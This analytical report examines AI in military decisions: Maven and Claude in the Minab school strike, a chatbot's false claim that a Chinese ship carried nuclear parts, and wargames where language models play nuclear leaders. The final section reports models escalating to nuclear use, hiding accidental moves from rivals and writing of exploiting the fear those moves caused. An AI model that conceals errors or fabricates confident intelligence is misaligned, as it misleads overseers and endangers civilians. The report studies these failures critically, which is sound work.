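On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US databases still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Unlike the laboratory experiments, in which one person weighed one piece of advice, the Minab strike involved analysts, lawyers and commanders who all had a chance to question the target, and none of them corrected the listing.

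The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October 2026, so most of the details come from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties. It identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News. This may be a misunderstanding, since 168 was earlier the official total for everyone killed. In the first days after the strike, The Washington Post (2026) cited a toll of at least 175, also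 from state media. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is software that the American company Palantir makes for the US military. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and other information from more than 150 inputs. According to Military Times, Maven then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons to use against them and assembles strike plans. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks targets within Maven by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

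People then review the proposals. US Central Command (Centcom) carried out the Minab strike. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, and a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person has approved is far from an autonomous weapon.

In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets, partly because they had to work out how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. Accounts differ on how many targets it produced. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Military Times refers to hundreds of strike coordinates. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

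The software saves time on compiling and ranking targets, but much less on finding out what a building is used for today, which may require a new satellite image, an internet search or a question to someone who knows the town. If planners propose ten times as many targets in a day and the same number of people examine them, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

Maven can also recognise objects in images. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software may well have improved since then. The accounts of the inquiry do not attribute the strike to a mistake in image recognition, and the wrong label was in the records before Maven processed them.

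### A school with a military label

The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the records of potential targets and gives each one a reference number, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* explains. Some of the old intelligence on Iran came from a database called MIDB and some from MARS, a newer AI-powered system that is supposed to replace it.

The label on the Minab site was once reasonable. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and an IRGC base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

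The school could be found through public sources. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's website and online history, and Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings. This evidence had been public for years, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and almost no independent evidence within reach.

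In 2019, nearly seven years before the strike, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool. The analyst had done what verification requires by comparing an old record with newer evidence. But the tool was not connected to the main database that the military uses for targeting, so the database kept its old label and the finding never reached the people who chose the targets.

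Early accounts disagree on how the building was labelled. One person told The Washington Post that it had been identified as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but was unsure whether US forces had hit the school by accident or mistaken it for the depot. Later accounts of the inquiry describe the site as an uncorrected IRGC entry that went through the targeting process. Reuters found that the only places hit within five kilometres of the school between 28 February and 2 March were the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound, which fits this explanation better than a stray missile does.

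### Onto the list for the first day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's target list, and the Minab site was labelled as an IRGC site.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for information that needed re-verification. These alerts offered the first clear opportunity to stop the strike. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had reviewed mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every record before the war began. This order was sensible up to a point, since a missile launcher can drive away in minutes, but a building's use can also change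 completely while its coordinates stay the same.

An alert meant that a senior officer had to approve the site before it could join the strike list, according to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian account of CNN's reporting. Senior commanders gave that approval, and two people told CNN that they did so for "expediency", as Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The human in the loop at this step had the authority to say no and an explicit warning that the information was old.

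The site then went into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as one of the first day's targets. Further reviews followed, in a process that normally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If these reviewers all took the label from the same record, their agreement added no evidence that it was correct. A legal justification drafted by Claude would have the same problem, because it would repeat the old label in legal language. No public account establishes whether a lawyer reviewing the Minab strike read one.

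The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have approached the Minab site differently, but none of their members looked at it. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was optional but had become routine in recent years.

The first missile hit between about 11:16 and 11:20 a.m., according to witness and media accounts that Airwars collected. The teachers had just told pupils that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

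### Time and staff

Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the operation, so more than 1,000 potential targets had to be assessed and approved within days. If planners had three days, a commander who personally approved every target without sleeping would have had just over four minutes for each. Several teams working in parallel would have had more time for each target, but probably not enough to investigate every old record from the beginning.

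Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. If a basic check of one site takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. Ten people would need 50 hours each, while one person would need more than 12 ordinary working weeks. One person therefore could not check every target, only a small sample.

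Restoring the staff would not have been enough, because Centcom had also decided not to involve the group in planning and operations. Officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the Minab site, but one seems to have had a good chance of doing so, since the team's job was to identify nearby civilians and the building had a website and a playground.

The shortage of time was quite different from the one Petrov faced because the United States was starting this attack. Its leaders decided when it would begin and how many places it would hit on the first day, whereas Petrov could not choose when the alarm would sound. Commanders could have left fixed sites with outdated records until the second or third day. People and equipment might have moved out in the meantime, which would have been a military disadvantage, but the buildings would still have been there. Checking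 was hard for the reviewers lower down, who had a deadline and no link to the 2019 note, but for the commanders who set aside the warnings, the problem looks much more like a loss of willingness to check.

Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to point out stale or contradictory intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. If the expectation was wrong, these staff were treating the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked, which is a version of the error of omission. The belief was easy to test. A planner could have asked one of the Palantir employees who kept the software running at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa whether Maven looked for old records, or entered a record with an obvious fault to see what happened.

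The two failures were nearly opposite. Some staff relied on Maven for warnings it did not give, while their commanders overrode warnings that the target-development platform did give. Overriding those warnings looks like algorithm aversion, although the motive was apparently haste rather than distrust of software. Telling everyone at Centcom to trust machines less would have helped only with the first failure.

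Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, describe even less checking. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, this check mainly confirmed that the target was male, although the army knew that about one label in ten was wrong. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Shereshevsky's experiments also challenge the idea that people approve whatever software recommends, because the Israeli personnel who took part distrusted a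 targeting tool and showed no automation bias. The officers' account and the experimental results could both be accurate, since participants in an experiment do not have a commander pressing them for more targets. If the officers' account is right, Lavender also differs from Minab because software produced the doubtful label, whereas people had labelled the Minab site years before Maven processed it.

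### The argument over blame

The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence, the rush to finish the target list and the staff cuts. In the Los Angeles Times account, a Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. They added that users' understanding of tools like Maven often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

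In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people rather than AI for the strike. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Semafor argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, also told Military Times that AI was not the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

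Semafor's argument is plausible for a system instructed to compare old labels with new images and public websites. But Maven had more than 150 inputs, and the site was still recommended as a target. Being able to process a lot of information does not help if nobody has connected the relevant source or set the software to look for contradictions.

Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that human error cannot be separated from the software, because the software affects how people process intelligence and reach decisions. This is a fair objection to how both sides frame the dispute, but it does not show how much Maven mattered in this case.

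On the public evidence, the disaster could probably have happened without Maven. The label was wrong years before the war, the 2019 note had already failed to reach the people who needed it, and commanders overrode alerts that came from outside Maven. Since the IRGC's navy was a high priority, planners working by hand might well have selected the same site. Maven probably made a target list of this size practical in the time available, and gave some staff a false reason to think the data had been checked. The claim about staff depends on anonymous officials' descriptions of an unpublished document. Those officials may have an interest in spreading the blame, and Palantir has an obvious interest in avoiding it.

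Publishing the inquiry could settle some of this. Cohen reported in July that an officer from outside Centcom had submitted the findings in April and that Centcom had kept them since. Commanders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual post-strike assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead together. They also said Centcom had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from it.

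In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay publication until after the November midterms at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. This requirement may have little effect, because the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon finishes, and it maintains that the investigation is still going on.

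A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the early findings showed more than "a blameless mistake". The legal debate was still active on 17 November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered whether the strike had violated the laws of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

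### Software that re-checks the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a new function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, including inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The earlier expectation about Maven was therefore at least partly correct.

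Whether the new function counts as verification depends on what data it can read. With access only to the main database, it would find an IRGC label and an old date for Minab, and might flag the date. The target-development platform had already flagged it, so the commander would get the same warning twice. If the function could also read the tool that held the 2019 note, it would find a second observation, by a person who had noticed the changes. That would be real evidence against the label, and software is well suited to finding one forgotten comment among millions. If it also had access to recent satellite images and the public internet, it could find the football pitch and the school's website without the analyst's help.

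Even then, the same platform would be recommending the target and looking for faults in it, so a mistake shared by both functions could go unnoticed. If Maven attached the wrong coordinates to a building, the re-review might fetch a clear new image of the wrong place and find nothing suspicious. A person who opened the image separately, or a different system using its own map data, would have a better chance of noticing the error. The new function is therefore best treated as a way to find evidence for someone else to examine.

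The public description also leaves out how often the function works. A few caught anomalies are encouraging, but they don't show how many bad targets it missed or how many good ones it wrongly flagged. The Pentagon could measure both by planting known errors in old records, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and running the function without telling the reviewers which records were wrong. The Minab record as it stood on 27 February would be an obvious choice.

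If the re-review is highly accurate, staff may stop checking targets it has not flagged, as can happen with other highly accurate aids. This is no reason to remove the function, because there would probably still be fewer wrong strikes than before.

Somebody still has to act on the flags. At Minab, commanders had a warning and approved the target anyway. A better warning might have changed their minds, since "this appears to be a school" is much harder to dismiss than "this record is old". A rule would be more dependable. The military could require that no flagged site goes on a target list until a named person has recorded recent, separate evidence of how the site is used. Commanders in a hurry would have to break that rule openly, whereas they could satisfy the existing procedure by approving the site.

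### If the site had belonged to a nuclear-armed state

Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the war had already begun when the missiles hit the school. The strike therefore could not have led Iran to use nuclear weapons, and it provides no direct evidence about how a nuclear-armed government would respond to a similar mistake.

An older case is more relevant to nuclear escalation. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that July that the CIA had located the office with a flawed method, that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, and that no review had caught either mistake. President Clinton apologised, but China's government did not accept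 that it was an accident. Crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts with the United States. The crisis stayed diplomatic, probably in part because China was not otherwise involved in the fighting and the strike had not hit anything its nuclear forces depended on.

A wrong label could be much more dangerous in a war between two nuclear-armed states, where it could lead to inadvertent escalation. One side's database might list a building as an army supply depot when the other side had turned it into a command post for mobile nuclear missiles five years earlier. If the attacker bombed it on the first day along with hundreds of conventional targets, the victim might have trouble telling the strike from the start of a campaign to destroy its nuclear weapons, because conventional and nuclear forces are often entangled. If its leaders feared losing the ability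 to retaliate, they might disperse their missiles, raise their alert level or, in the worst case, fire first. The attacker would then see those preparations without knowing that its own mistake had caused them.

The attacker might still limit the damage by admitting the mistake quickly, but Minab gives little reason to expect this. Although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) quoted President Trump as saying in March that the strike "was done by Iran". In July he was still saying that nobody might ever be able to explain it. Military investigators and political leaders have reasons to delay an admission, such as legal liability and embarrassment. In a nuclear crisis, an explanation months later would be useless, and the other side might not believe one that followed a false denial.

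A military planning to strike a nuclear-armed state would probably take more care than Centcom did. Intelligence agencies also watch known nuclear sites far more closely than an old naval compound in Minab, so their records on those sites should be more up to date. That protects sites they have already labelled correctly, but it does little for a depot that has become a command post without their noticing. Analysts working on Iran left fixed buildings with ordinary labels like this until last. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how another false report led American forces to start planning an operation against a Chinese ship during the 2026 war.

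## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot. By the time officials found the mistake and called off the operation, armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. Lillis and Cohen reported the episode for CNN on 18 September.

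Ynetnews and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* retell CNN's story. The Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific had produced intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

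### A single account

The story depends on anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and other outlets could repeat it without adding evidence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, cites four people for the planned interception but only two of them for the armed boarding party. Just one person said that the report "almost started a war".

The Pentagon and the Hawaii headquarters did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The Pentagon's silence proves little. It could easily have denied an invented story, but militaries often refuse to discuss intelligence.

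CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying and did not specify where it was going. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The use of secret signals intelligence suggests a government system, since a commercial chatbot could have read it only if somebody had supplied classified material. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick", so the difference may not matter much.

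Soon after CNN's story, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for an official investigation. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The senators wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine this episode and the Minab strike, and to look for similar undisclosed failures. One of CNN's sources had said that the ship incident was not an isolated case.

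Warner and Reed's letter cites public reports and does not independently confirm CNN's account, though as the senior Democrats on the Senate intelligence and armed services committees, they may know more than they can say. The letter says that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the report, whereas the news accounts mention the Hawaii headquarters only as the source of the manifest intelligence. Both could be right, since the Hawaii headquarters belongs to the wider command, but an inquiry would need to establish whose reviewers should have caught the error.

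### How the claim lost its history

Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the cause of the original mistake is uncertain. Ynetnews calls it a hallucination, the usual term for AI output that sounds credible but is false. Someone may instead have misread a true answer. Vacuum pumps and high-strength metals, for example, can be used in enriching uranium but also have many civilian uses. If an analyst asks whether anything on a manifest could help a weapons programme, a chatbot could truthfully answer yes for a lot of harmless cargo. Someone summarising that answer carelessly might then write that the cargo is for a weapons programme.

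The analyst knew that the answer came from a chatbot and was in the best position to challenge it. According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI also increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Any of these factors might explain what happened, but there is no public evidence about what this analyst thought or checked.

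The second use of AI made the mistake much harder for others to notice. Suppose the chatbot had answered that one item on the manifest "may be consistent with" centrifuge parts. An officer who saw this answer on the analyst's screen, under the analyst's question, would know that a chatbot was guessing from a list of goods. An officer who instead read "the vessel is carrying centrifuge components" in a formatted report, under a reference number and the name of a military command, would have no particular reason to doubt it. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says military officials treated it as regular intelligence.

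Even a suspicious reader would have had trouble testing the claim without knowing which parts came from the manifest, which came from intercepts and which the chatbot had inferred. The mixture of sources may also have made the report more convincing, because a manifest, intercepts and open sources look like three kinds of evidence that agree. But if the chatbot inferred the connection between them, all three could have been accurate without any of them showing that the ship carried nuclear parts.

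*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the episode as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the report's readers probably did not know that a machine had identified the cargo. If so, the term fits them poorly, because they were trusting a colleague's report in the usual format, and a warning to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them.

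The missing label may have mattered a great deal. If American officers share the preference for human sources that Shereshevsky found among Israeli personnel, they would give a report with no sign of AI the extra trust they reserve for human sources.

In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026), Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst, lists what should stay attached to intelligence as it passes from one person to the next, including the origin and limits of the sources, the evidence for and against the judgement, and a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. Suitor has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that helps agencies adopt AI. But he makes a good point that reviewers cannot tell what an analyst left out when giving material to an AI system.

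Under the Pentagon's principles, military AI should already be traceable. But officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different instructions, with no single standard for verifying their output. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that analysts were still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

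A report without a clear origin can also be mistaken for independent confirmation of its own claim. Once it is in a classified database, another analyst's chatbot may find it and cite it as a second source. If the issuing command later withdraws the report, the command has to find every summary that used it. Nothing public suggests that the report about the Chinese ship was mistaken for a second source, but its wide circulation would have made this possible.

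### Bad intelligence officers, with and without AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and once worked in intelligence for the US Air Force, told Keating that the military had bad intelligence officers long before it had AI. She described a bad officer as one who does not tell colleagues how uncertain the data is, or even ask where it came from. AI makes it much easier for such an officer to feel confident, and harder to see the data's origin.

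She is right that the basic failure is old. An analyst without AI could have misread the manifest and written a confident report with no caveats. But that analyst would have put the argument together personally, and could at least have explained afterwards which document had suggested nuclear parts. An analyst who receives a finished conclusion from a chatbot may be unable to explain where it came from.

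AI also removes a rough signal of quality. Writing a report in the proper format used to take time and some training, so a polished report usually meant that somebody had worked on it. A chatbot can produce the same polish in seconds, whether the analysis is good or bad. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers compare AI tools to human sources. Two of them had run articulate, well-placed sources who filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses, and whose reports passed review for months. They see the same problem in AI tools, whose output never includes "I'm not sure" and reads as authoritatively as a briefing document.

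AI makes this worse because it has sped up drafting far more than checking. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." An analyst may get an answer in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to validate the sources. A commander who already has a report that looks complete will be tempted not to wait.

### The check before the boarding

Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation. They then discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The public accounts leave out who decided to look again, why, and how they found the error.

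How reassuring the outcome is depends on why someone took a second look. If a standing rule requires someone to trace the intelligence before any boarding, it would probably work again, but if one officer just happened to be curious, the next false report might get through. It is also unclear whether officials learned what the cargo was or only found that nothing supported the claim about it. Either would be a good reason to stop, but only the first would show that the ship was harmless.

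The officers probably lacked a reason to check the report more than they lacked time. It looked normal, and its claim was easy to believe during a war that Washington was fighting to keep nuclear weapons out of Iran. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so officers would normally have hours or days to follow it while somebody called the analyst or reread the manifest intelligence. A nearby port might have shortened that, but they still had much longer than Petrov or the Patriot crews.

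By the time anyone traced the claim about the cargo, American forces were already moving. Unlike the bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980, they faced no threat that required them to move before the claim was checked. The preparations also carried some risk, because the ship's crew could have noticed the aircraft and called for help.

### Did the report almost start a war?

If CNN's account is accurate, the report nearly caused American forces to board a Chinese ship. A war would have required several more decisions, and people could have contained the crisis at each one.

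| Decision still to come | Who would have made it | How they could have contained the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go ahead with the boarding | US commanders, possibly the White House | Follow the ship and keep checking |
| Whether to let the boarding party on | The ship's captain, possibly on orders from China | Stop and allow a search |
| What to do after finding no nuclear parts | Washington | Release the ship and admit the mistake |
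| How to answer the boarding | Beijing | Protest, demand compensation or cancel talks |
| Whether to fire if warships confront each other | Naval commanders and both capitals | Keep a distance and talk |
| Whether to widen the fighting after a first clash | Washington and Beijing | Agree to a ceasefire |
| Whether to attack bases, radars or satellites that also serve nuclear forces | Washington and Beijing | Leave them alone |
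| Whether to raise nuclear alert levels or threaten nuclear use | Washington and Beijing | Keep nuclear forces at their normal readiness |

The second decision could have killed people. In April 2026 the US Navy stopped the Iranian-flagged cargo ship Touska in the Gulf of Oman. SAN's *Trump says ship seized by US had 'gift from China' for Iran* reports that the crew refused orders to stop, and that President Trump said the Navy responded by "blowing a hole in the engine room". If a Chinese crew had also refused to stop, American forces might have killed Chinese sailors over cargo their ship was not carrying.

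The seizure of the Touska also gives some idea of how Beijing might have responded. American officials claimed that the ship was carrying Chinese chemicals for missiles. China's foreign ministry rejected "any false association and speculation". Both governments had a reason to stay calm because Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 14 and 15 May. Iran, whose flag the ship was flying, responded with drone attacks on the US Navy, according to Pulse Nigeria's *US says seized Iranian ship was carrying Chinese chemicals* (2026). But Iran, unlike China, had already been fighting the United States.

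A Chinese ship would have mattered more to Beijing than Chinese cargo on another country's ship. International law normally requires the flag state's consent before anyone boards a ship on the high seas, although a country at war may claim a right to search neutral ships for contraband. China's defence minister had already warned Washington not to interfere in China's affairs after Trump ordered a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

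The closest precedent is from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Saudi officials then inspected it in port with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise and the Chinese government was furious, but nobody fired a shot. Even the deadly bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 led to no fighting between the two countries. The Yinhe precedent is only partly reassuring, however, because China's navy is far stronger now and American forces never stormed the ship.

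"Almost started a war" is therefore probably an exaggeration. The source may know of dangers that CNN did not report, such as a Chinese warship nearby. Without such a danger, a diplomatic crisis was much more likely than combat. China would have been at a disadvantage fighting in the Middle East, where the United States has far larger forces.

The decisions in the table would also have become harder to get right as the crisis went on. If sailors had died, Chinese leaders would have faced public anger, and American leaders would have had to admit that a chatbot's mistake had caused the deaths. Washington might have been tempted to defend the false report, and Beijing might have seen the nuclear accusation as a pretext. After a clash at sea, either side could have alarmed the other by moving forces in the western Pacific as a precaution.

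Nuclear weapons would probably have mattered only if the fighting had spread and threatened forces that China or the United States needed for retaliation. Although China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, its leaders might disperse mobile missiles to protect them. American analysts would then have to judge whether China was hiding the missiles or preparing to launch them. If a chatbot made that judgement and another AI step put it into a standard report, commanders might have only minutes to trace the claim to its source, while the officers tracking the ship probably had hours.

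## Language models as advisers in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the Chinese ship case got a fact wrong, and someone could probably have found the mistake by rereading the cargo manifest. In a nuclear crisis, a leader or an aide might also ask a language model what to do, and its advice would be harder to check. If the model recommended one small nuclear strike on a military base to make the other side stop fighting, an aide could verify that the base exists and that a missile can reach it. But nobody could verify that the enemy would stop, because conclusive evidence would come only after the strike.

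People can still challenge such advice by asking what assumptions it rests on or by rephrasing the question. How much that challenge matters depends on what models tend to recommend and whether people would act on it. Researchers have published a fair amount about the recommendations since 2024, but almost nothing about whether people would follow them.

### Twenty-one crises between invented powers

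In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 steps that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each step a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. At 125 a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, at 450 it fires a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target, and at 850 it threatens to destroy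 major cities.

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude (% of games) | Gemini (% of games) | GPT-5.2 (% of games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threat against cities (850) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. This figure is probably a little too high, because he counts every move at 450 or above, including those at 850 and 950, which are only threats. He mentions three occasions when a state threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if none of those three games counts as nuclear use, nuclear weapons were used in about four games out of five.

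All-out war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it. The other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war. Payne explains this in the text, but his totals count accidents together with deliberate moves, which a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, calls "a huge red flag". The criticism is fair for GPT-5.2's 14 per cent, but it doesn't affect Claude's record of never reaching all-out war or the finding that no model chose any of the eight steps involving a concession. The mildest move any model made was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions.

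GPT-5.2 escalated more often and won more games when there was a deadline. In scenarios with no fixed end, it reached the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four games against other models. In scenarios that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne can't be sure that the deadline alone caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. Even so, an aide who types "we have ten minutes" into a prompt to get a quick answer may also change the advice.

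### An attack warning with nothing to test it against

One of Payne's scenarios resembles a false alarm. The briefing tells each leader that the enemy is preparing a massive nuclear strike, that intelligence agencies are highly confident of this, and that failure to act first "means certain destruction".

In its game against Gemini, Claude questioned the warning in its written reasoning. The briefing also rated the state's intelligence as moderate with significant gaps, and Claude wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could start the exchange it was trying to prevent. Claude first returned its forces to their original positions, but it later escalated and won. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, arguing that the time for a pre-emptive strike was running out.

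Claude challenged the report, while another model acted on it. Neither could verify it, because the game had no radar or second agency to consult. Like Petrov's doubts in 1983, Claude's were sensible and rested on reasoning alone. Such scepticism would help a leader during a false alarm but would delay the response to a real attack.

### How the models read each other

Claude predicted its rival's next move to within 50 points 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Every conventional action on the escalation ladder lies between 3 and 100, so a prediction could easily come close in an ordinary exchange, while an error of 100 points could mean predicting a nuclear threat when the rival launched a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated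 them by 55.

The most damaging mistakes came late in games with deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as weakening resolve, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won the game. Gemini twice predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2's largest attacks, even though in one of those games it had written that repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike. A human adviser could make the same error, since people also learn to discount a rival who keeps bluffing. But a leader who read only a model's forecast would miss any doubts in its reasoning.

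Simulated accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and the program informed only the side that had caused them. The prompts included a suggestion that this side consider explaining what had happened, but no model sent its rival a message saying that a move had been unintended. Some wrote about exploiting the fear the accident had created. Their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne regards as a classic error of attribution. That seems harsh, because more than four in five nuclear-level moves in the tournament were deliberate. The models' silence is more worrying, because if an adviser recommended saying nothing after a real misfire, the other side would have to guess whether it was deliberate and would have good reason to assume, wrongly, that it was.

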